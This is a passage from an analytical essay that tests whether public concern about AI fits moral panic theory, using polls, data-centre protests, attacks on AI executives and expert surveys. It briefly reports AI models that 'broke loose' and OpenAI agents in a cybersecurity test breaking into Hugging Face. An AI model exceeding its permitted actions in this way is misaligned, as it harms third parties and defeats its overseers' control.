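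The gaps between polls also make it harder to tell whether a statement changed public opinion. Pew's polls were eight months apart, and in that time two open letters appeared, *The New York Times* published a famous chatbot conversation, and many people used ChatGPT for the first time. A survey that interviewed the same people just before and just after a letter could help isolate its effect, especially if some of them hadn't heard about it. The same problem applies to the employees' statement in 2026. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) linked it to AI models that had broken loose, and the public was reading about those incidents too.

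## Whether anyone has become the folk devil

A moral panic needs someone to accuse, but the research letter of 2015 and the extinction statement of May 2023 warned about AI without accusing anyone. Goode counts drug dealers, hippies and the psychologist Timothy Leary as folk devils in the LSD panic of the 1960s. He thinks people believed false stories about the drug partly because the stories included such characters. If concern about AI has no folk devil, it is closer to the Y2K scare than to a moral panic, however many people are worried.

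### Distrust, opposition, anger and violence

People may react to AI by distrusting the companies that make or use it, opposing a policy or a building, feeling anger at identifiable people, or committing violence. These four reactions are easy to confuse, and news reports often call all of them a backlash. Fortune (2026), for example, described two incidents near the home of OpenAI's chief executive as part of "a wave of backlash, sometimes violent and other times not".

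Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criterion of hostility requires the public to see a group as an enemy of respectable society, so only anger at people and violence against them or their property count. Someone can campaign against a data centre because they expect it to raise their electricity bill, without thinking that the engineers are wicked.

### Trust in companies

Most Americans don't trust businesses with AI. In 2026, 27% told Gallup that they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Distrust eased for two years after public concern jumped in 2023, while Pew's measure of concern stayed close to its peak. If the public had been turning against the companies, trust should have fallen over those years.

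The recent decline is sharper among adults under 30. In a year, the share who expressed trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. This is the strongest sign in the trust figures that some people are becoming more hostile, but having no trust in a business is much milder than seeing it as an enemy.

Some of the distrust concerns problems that companies could fix. In March 2026, 76% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Companies can answer that complaint by disclosing more, which is much easier than shedding a reputation as a folk devil.

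Gallup's question is also about businesses in general, so a respondent may have been thinking of a bank or an employer rather than OpenAI. Favourability ratings of AI companies and their executives, repeated over several years, would be a better test, though they would also need careful interpretation. Elon Musk, for example, runs an AI company, but a fall in his ratings could easily be a reaction to his work for the US government.

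### Opposition to data centres

Americans feel much more strongly about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI systems run on. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% opposed building one locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, a figure that has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

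Opposition to local data centers is also growing, but opinion on AI policy in general has not shifted. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% in March to 61% in July on the same question. Over the same four months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

Opponents mostly give practical reasons. When Gallup asked them to explain in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, including traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself. Quinnipiac's results look similar, with 72% of opponents citing electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise. But Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so its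 poll can't show how many people also objected to AI or to the companies.

Most of these objections would apply equally to an aluminium smelter. Someone could fight a planning application because of them without seeing anyone as a villain.

The protests have led to arrests. Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far*, reports that most of those arrested by early August had behaved peacefully and broken only minor rules. Arrest counts depend on how strictly officials run meetings as well as on how angry the public is, so 37 arrests are weak evidence of hostility.

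Threats are stronger evidence because they have a human target. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says that local officials in data-centre disputes were reporting threats by September. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found some of the most threatening online language in arguments over local planning decisions. The target in such cases is often a councillor who backed a project rather than someone who builds AI.

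### Attacks and threats

The table lists the main recent attacks with a reported link to AI or the infrastructure it uses. The details of the European cases come from *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for a counter-terrorism research centre.

| Date | Target | Who was responsible | Reason given or suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Construction site of an AI campus in Meudon, France | An anarchist cell | Surveillance and the war in Gaza |
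| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | An anarchist network, Vulkangruppe | Fossil fuels and the energy use of AI data centres |
| 6 April 2026 | A councillor's home in Indianapolis | No suspect at first | A note reading "No Data Centers" |
| 7 April 2026 | A research centre under construction in Pisa and electrical sites near Bourges | Anarchist cells | Links between technology, research and war |
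| 10 April 2026 | The home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the company's headquarters | One man, according to prosecutors | Human extinction |
| Indictment reported November 2026 | An electricity substation serving a data centre in Mesa, Arizona | One man, according to prosecutors | Not clear from the charges |

The case involving OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, is the clearest example of hostility towards an AI executive. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a 20-year-old travelled from Texas to kill him. The man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The Molotov cocktail started a small fire on a metal gate, according to OPB's *Man accused in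 Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), and nobody was hurt.

Police found him with kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which named several AI executives and investors, listed purported addresses for them, and called for people to kill them. It warned of "our impending extinction" and ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. The letter treats Altman as a folk devil, a sinner rather than a man who has made an engineering mistake.

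But he was one man, and his lawyer says he had acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's report on a July hearing, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

Two days after the fire, shots were fired near Altman's house. Fortune described the two incidents together as the most visible attacks on an AI chief executive so far, though it noted that the target of the second was unclear. OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the shooting had nothing to do with Altman, and police charged two people with negligent discharge of a gun. The shooting shouldn't count as an attack on the AI industry, and including it doubles the total.

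In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, a councillor who had supported a data centre. Police told CBS News that the shooting was "an isolated, targeted incident". Opposition to data centres was widespread in the county, but according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026), it had never turned violent before. Abrams (2026) likewise writes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many of Gibson's constituents objected loudly and one of them used a gun.

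The Arizona case is harder to interpret. The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) lists charges of arson, burglary, weapons offences and criminal damage. None of these charges depends on the defendant's views on AI, and a substation can serve customers unrelated to AI.

Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, describe a surge in threats and violent language, but only one serious attempt to harm anyone. They examined records showing that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt or arrested. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic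 under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft. That sounds more like a personal grievance than a view about AI.

GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, found online sympathy for Altman's attacker, including a comment that "this should be a nightly occurrence". It is hard to say how common such views are. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, the Soufan Center found hundreds of threatening posts but judged them a small fraction of the wider discussion.

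### Whether the attacks share a target

Lubrano sees these attacks as the work of separate individuals and cells converging on similar targets, rather than as a coordinated campaign or isolated incidents. He may be right about the targets, since power lines and data centres keep recurring, but the motives have much less in common. The man accused of attacking Altman's home feared extinction, the Indianapolis gunman apparently objected to a building, and the anarchists wrote about war and surveillance.

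*Beyond Misuse*, an article in a West Point journal on terrorism, attributes this scatter to an "accountability gap" that AI creates. Suppose an algorithm rejects someone's claim for benefits. Its designers built it months earlier and knew nothing about the claimant, and no official made the decision. The claimant has been harmed but can't name who caused it. According to the theory, anger then moves to whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a councillor or a power station.

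The article presents this as a theory and doesn't test it against a representative set of cases. If it is correct, AI is an awkward subject for a moral panic, because the gap that makes people look for a culprit also stops them from agreeing on one. Blame would land in a different place each time, as in Ungar's roulette.

Nobody can yet say whether such violence is increasing over the long term because, as Lubrano points out, there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks. Such attacks go back to at least 2011, when an extremist group killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico. Vulkangruppe has been active since the same year. In 2012, anarchists wounded the head of a nuclear engineering company in Italy. In spring 2025, attackers hit Tesla dealerships in several European cities after anarchist blogs called for action against the company as a symbol of surveillance and environmental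 harm. These people were hostile to technology companies, but AI was at most one of their reasons.

### Blame for a documented incident

Two accusations in November 2026 were peaceful and came from much more respectable sources. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

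Two days later came a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported on it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. It had also published the 2023 extinction statement, so blame has become more specific, at least among campaigners.

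Either company would count as a folk devil under Goode's broadest description of what a panic needs, that "somebody's doing something that's not right that needs to be corrected", but so would the defendant in almost every lawsuit. The stricter idea of an enemy of respectable society is more useful, because it concerns what kind of person the accused is supposed to be. California's complaint is instead about an event with a date, a victim and a cause that a court can examine. OpenAI can contest the facts, and if it loses, a judge can order a remedy.

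But a guilty person can still become a folk devil. Some of the Mods and Rockers had broken the law, but they became folk devils because their offences came to represent a whole type of young person. The equivalent here would be if people took the Hugging Face break-in as proof that people who build AI are wicked as a class, which the plaintiffs don't claim in the lawsuit.

The statement about Anthropic comes a little closer to creating a folk devil, because it accuses the company of hypocrisy, which is a fault of character. But it names one company and refers to particular decisions, which readers can check. Its signatories also included accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They may well dislike Anthropic, but are unlikely to have signed out of fear of AI.

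### AI systems and their users

Some people may see AI itself as the villain. Ryazanov and colleagues found that news stories in early 2023 increasingly described AI as the source of a danger. But Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criterion is about groups of people, so an AI system could be a folk devil only by analogy, if the public treated it as a wrongdoer with its own intentions.

*The Digital Construction of Artificial Intelligence as a Crime Threat* (2026), a conference abstract, looked for folk devils in the comments on a YouTube video called "Can Artificial Intelligence Commit Crimes?". It excluded 56 comments that were only emojis, video requests or feedback on the channel, and sorted the other 173 into categories drawn from moral panic theory. The "folk devil" category contained 45 comments, about a quarter of those sorted. Another 50 played the threat down, 28 of them with a joke.

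When commenters on a video about criminal machines held someone responsible for crimes committed by AI, they most often named programmers, designers, developers, users or technology companies (33 comments). The study counts all of these as one group, so it doesn't show whether viewers blamed the companies or the users.

The study is too small to show much more than that. It covers one video, whose title prompts viewers to discuss guilt, and it has no earlier comments for comparison, so it can't show that hostility grew. The abstract also has an error in its figures. It lists 30 comments, or 29%, as treating AI as a threat, but 30 out of 173 is 17%. The 29% would match the 50 comments that played the threat down.

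People who use AI are poor candidates for the folk devil because there are so many of them. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, only 27% of Americans said they had never used AI tools. The drug users of earlier panics were a minority whom most people could regard as different from themselves. A panic about AI users would need to focus on a narrower group, such as students who cheat, and teachers would be more likely to take part in it than the general public.

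### The "doomers"

In some ways, the people who warn about AI look more like traditional folk devils than the people who build it. They are a small group with unusual beliefs and powerful critics. "Doomer" is a common and usually unfriendly name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Fortune used it for the suspect in the headline of *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

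After the attack, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, San Francisco's district attorney asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. By June, federal agencies were tracking "anti-tech extremism", according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026), which relies on internal documents obtained by Wired. One of the documents contained a warning that large protests over AI could turn into civil unrest.

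Part of this fits Cohen's account, in which a shocking event leads officials to warn about a whole category of people, most of whom had nothing to do with it. But several specialists in extremism have argued against generalising in this way. Lubrano warns against treating critics of technology as deluded or criminal, and an article from the Lowy Institute describes the campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of "genuine public concern, not extremism".

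The public also shows little sign of sharing this hostility. Many Americans share some of the campaigners' worries, which makes it difficult to portray the campaigners as enemies of society. If hostility towards them did spread, it would be a moral panic about critics of AI and would not show that concern about AI was itself a panic.

### Whether folk devils have to be weak

AI executives have far more powerful supporters than the Mods and Rockers did. After the attack on Altman's home, an FBI official said the bureau would not tolerate "threats against our nation's innovation leaders". Critcher's doubts about whether bankers could be folk devils also apply to AI executives.

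Goode's own example, Leary, suggests that a folk devil need not be weak. Leary was a former Harvard academic and a celebrity. He became a folk devil because people thought he was corrupting the young, and his fame made that accusation more alarming.

According to Lubrano, the man accused of attacking Altman's home had earlier called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. Mangione's admirers see a chief executive's power as part of the offence. So AI executives can be folk devils, at least to some people. The example also suggests that part of the anger is about chief executives in general and would exist without AI.

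### Scores for hostility

Concern about AI risk did not meet the hostility criterion from 2015 to 2022. The main public statements about AI in those years accused nobody, and the groups that attacked scientists and engineers were small and opposed modern technology as a whole.

The folk devil criterion is not met for 2023 to 2025 either. The pause letter of March 2023 criticized "unelected tech leaders", which put some blame on identifiable people. But trust in businesses' use of AI then improved slightly, and the attacks of 2025 had more to do with surveillance, war and the environment than with fear of AI.

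The criterion is partly met for 2026, though the evidence is weak. The evidence for extinction concern is an alleged attempt to kill an AI executive, some online approval of it, and a more accusing tone among campaigners. For general concern, it is threats against local officials and a shooting, both connected with data centres. Hostility has increased in both cases, but few people are known to have acted on it, and they have not settled on the same enemy. A folk devil has to be familiar to much of the public or to a defined section of it, and neither AI executives nor local officials are yet familiar in that role.

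## How widely the concern is shared

If half of Americans are worried about AI, that could mean half of every group, or nearly all of one group and hardly anyone in another. Either pattern could meet Goode and Ben-Yehuda's consensus criterion, which requires only some agreement within a defined part of society. Telling the patterns apart requires polls that split the answers by party, age and country, because the national trend combines every group.

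### Democrats and Republicans

In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Each figure includes independents who lean towards that party. In 2021 and 2023, the share who were concerned had been about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats (Tech Brew, 2025).

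The gap between Republicans and Democrats closed between 2023 and 2025 as Republicans became less concerned and Democrats more so. Republican concern had risen from the mid-forties in 2021 to 59% in 2023, then fell to 50% in 2025. Democratic concern rose from 31% to 46% and then to 51% over the same years. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives margins of error of 2.8 points for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats in a survey smaller than those of 2023 and 2025, so neither party's change since 2023 is likely to be due to chance.

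Taken alone, the Republican figures look a little like a panic. Concern among Republicans rose after 2021, but only about a third of that rise remained by 2025, which counts as a partial fade. Democratic concern had not faded, and the national figure fell by only two points.

The parties agree less about what to do. Apart from Monmouth's question about an agency, all the figures in this table come from Pew.

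| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour a federal agency to regulate AI (Monmouth) | January 2023 | 70% | 36% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | August 2024 | 64% | 55% |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 36% | 54% |
| Not confident in the government to regulate AI | August 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| Not confident in the government to regulate AI | February 2026 | 74% | 61% |
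| Not confident in companies to develop AI responsibly | February 2026 | 65% | 53% |

The Monmouth University Poll had only 805 respondents, so the margin of error for each party was probably ten or eleven points, but a 34-point gap between the parties is too wide to be due to chance. Republicans were the more worried party in both 2021 and 2023, so a lack of concern is unlikely to explain their opposition. A general dislike of federal agencies is a more likely reason.

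When a question doesn't mention a new agency, the gap between the parties is much smaller. In August 2024, majorities in both parties worried more that the government would do too little about AI than too much. Surveys by three other research groups also found cross-party agreement, according to Tech Brew. People seem to disagree more about who should regulate AI than about whether anyone should. In March 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively (54%) than trusted the United States, while a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

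Answers about the government also depend heavily on who is president. In 2024, under a Democratic president, Republicans were the less confident party. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parties had swapped places by February 2026, under a Republican president. Good Morning America suggested that the change of president was the reason, which is convincing because the two parties moved in opposite directions. The change may also explain some of the fall in Republican concern about AI, but it can't explain the 15-point rise in Democratic concern between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president throughout.

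More recently, Republicans and Democrats have come to disagree about AI companies. Gottfried and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the parties' views of the companies in 2024, but a 12-point gap in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in the Axios Harris Poll, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, and says Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies. That seems overstated, since 35% of Democrats in the same poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. The finding that the parties were equally worried dates from mid-2025, and the split over companies may have made their levels of worry diverge again since then.

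### Age groups that moved in opposite directions

The differences by age are larger. Pew Research Center has figures for four age groups since 2021. The last column of the table gives the retention ratio, which is the rise in concern from December 2022 to June 2026 divided by the rise from December 2022 to August 2023. A value above 1 means that concern has risen further since August 2023.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
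|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | 2.00 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | 1.21 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | 0.25 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | 0.88 |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group in 2023. It then rose another 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, while the national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026.

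The 13-point rise among adults under 30, who make up about a fifth of the adult population, added about 2.6 points to the national figure. The fall among people aged 50 to 64, who make up nearly a quarter, subtracted almost three. The other two age groups changed by three points or less, in opposite directions.

Small samples can also produce changes like these by chance. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gives margins of error for Pew's August 2024 survey of 4.1 points for adults under 30 and 3.1 points for those aged 50 to 64. The June 2026 survey was smaller (3,488 people, down from 5,410), so its margins should be about a quarter wider. The 2023 survey was twice as large as the 2024 one, so its margins should be narrower. The margin for the change since 2023 is therefore about six points for the younger group and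 four and a half for the older one. Both changes are more than twice their margins. The eight-point rise among young adults in the last year is only just outside its margin.

The ratio for people aged 50 to 64 is exactly on the line between a fade and a partial fade. Because of sampling error, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to a half. But concern in this group fell in three surveys in a row, so one odd sample can't explain the decline. Part of it may overlap with the decline among Republicans, though checking this would require figures broken down by both age and party.

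Middle-aged people became worried at the same time as everyone else and by about the same amount, so it would be strange to call this a panic among the middle-aged. Only the later part of the pattern is peculiar to them. Most of them still expect AI to reduce the number of jobs: 72% did in 2026, compared with 69% in 2024.

Young adults used to be the least worried age group but are now about as worried as people over 65. The share of young adults who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. In February 2026, 48% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people over 50 (Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds*). People under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, so using AI doesn't seem to have reassured young adults.

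The only comparable age breakdown on extinction comes from an older poll and shows the earlier pattern. In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried that AI could threaten human existence, compared with 46% of those under 35. Yet the under-35s, the age group least worried about extinction, were the keenest on regulation, with 76% wanting a federal AI agency compared with just under half of everyone older.

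### Sex, race and education

Women are somewhat more worried than men. In August 2024, 55% of women and 46% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, according to McClain and colleagues. In Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men*, from February 2026, 33% of women and 27% of men expected AI to affect them badly. The difference in optimism was larger, with 29% of men and 17% of women expecting a good effect. The 2024 and 2026 questions were different, so comparing the results can't show whether the gap is growing.

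Race made more difference in the 2024 survey, in which 54% of white adults, 47% of both black and Hispanic adults, and 28% of Asian adults were concerned. However, Pew's Asian sample represents only English speakers.

The clearest evidence on how education relates to concern about AI comes from outside the United States. In about half of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, people with less education were more likely to be worried about AI. Some less educated respondents declined to answer, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

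### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 50% of people in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 49% in Australia, 48% in Brazil and 47% in Greece. The share was 39% in Britain, 29% in Germany, 19% in India and 16% in South Korea, and 34% in the median country. Pew interviewed people outside the United States between January and April 2025, and Americans in June.

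A low figure doesn't always mean people are confident. In South Korea, 61% said they were equally concerned and excited. In India, fewer than half had heard even a little about AI, so many respondents knew of little to worry about. The concerned outnumbered the excited in all of the 25 countries except Israel and South Korea.

Hearing about AI does not by itself make people worried. Japan had the largest share of people who had heard a lot about it (53%), but only 28% were mainly concerned. In the United States, 47% had heard a lot and 50% were mainly concerned.

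Young Americans are also unusual in being nearly as worried as older Americans. In 18 of the 25 countries, older adults were more worried than younger ones, and in some the gap was large. In Greece, the figures were 59% for people aged 50 and over and 18% for those under 35, according to Pew Research Center. The American gap was already small by then, and a year later it had almost disappeared.

Pew has asked this question only once in most of these countries, so its data can't show whether they became worried together. The Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly survey, covers 30 countries and goes back to 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that in many of those countries, more people agreed in 2025 than in 2022 that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, though the change was uneven. Over the same years, Pew recorded a 12-point rise in American concern. The two surveys' questions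 are not equivalent, because a person can see more benefit in AI and still be more worried about it. But the improvement in opinion in so many countries is hard to explain if alarm rose worldwide after ChatGPT's release.

### Experts and the public

To compare the public with AI experts, McClain and colleagues surveyed 5,410 American adults from 12 to 18 August 2024 and 1,013 experts from 14 August to 31 October. The experts were US-based authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences.

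| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
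| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Not confident in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The first row has the widest gap, but the question was about how people do their jobs, not how many jobs there will be. An expert could expect AI to remove the tedious parts of office work and also to eliminate some office jobs.

Only 12% of the experts Pew identified completed the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part. Some of them were arguably not experts, since 40% were students. Three quarters were men, who tend to be more optimistic about AI, but this had little effect on the result. Among the experts, 11% of men and 24% of women were more concerned than excited, so equal numbers of men and women would have raised the overall figure only from 15% to about 18%.

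Experts and the public agree much more in the lower rows. Experts were as worried as the public about bias and inaccurate information, and had almost as little confidence in the companies. Among experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in industry. Experts and the public mainly disagree about jobs and whether the benefits are worth it.

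Most people who work on AI are less worried about it than everyone else, which makes it harder to argue that experts have frightened the public, although some prominent AI scientists have acted like the accredited experts in Cohen's account. There can still be consensus in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense, because the people who agree don't have to be the best informed.

### What people agree about

Most Americans agree that AI poses some real threat. In June 2026, 89% were more concerned than excited about AI or equally concerned and excited. Even in the least worried age group, 47% were more concerned than excited.

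Many people also agree that some of the harm will be serious. Two thirds of the public were highly concerned about inaccurate information in 2024. By 2026, at least 63% of every age group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. But very few people name AI as the country's most important problem, so the public agrees more on how much damage AI will do than on how urgent it is.

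Americans agree much less about who is at fault. Around six in ten lack confidence in AI companies, but 67% also lack confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The parties' views of the companies have also diverged since 2024. Adults under 30 come closest to meeting all three parts of the criterion. Most are worried and most expect job losses, but only 41% told Gallup they had no trust at all in businesses' use of AI, and people can distrust a business without blaming it for a threat.

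Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criterion requires only a minimum of agreement within one segment of society, so the worried don't all need to share one fear. A sceptic's objection that even the first part is illusory, because "concerned" combines people who fear different things, can be met by this point. A parent worried about chatbots, a translator losing work and someone who expects human extinction all give Pew the same answer.

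The reply is right about how many people have to agree, but those people still have to be worried about the same thing. Feminists and the New Right had little in common in the 1980s, yet both feared the stranger who abducted children. Worry about AI has no equivalent figure. But the objection goes too far if it means that the people worried about AI fall into separate camps. With 66% of the public highly concerned about inaccurate information and 56% about job losses, at least 22% must have been highly concerned about both. Job loss is the best candidate for a single shared fear, since majorities of every age group expect it, but people can expect job losses without thinking that anyone has done wrong.

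General concern therefore only partly meets the consensus criterion. People in both parties and all age groups agree that there is a threat, and many agree that it is serious, but no group has been shown to agree on who is to blame.

Concern about extinction also partly meets this criterion, within a narrower section of society. American liberals are a defined segment, and 61% of them were concerned about human extinction, an extremely serious threat, in YouGov's 2026 figures. It is unknown whether they also agree on who is responsible, because YouGov's question didn't cover blame.
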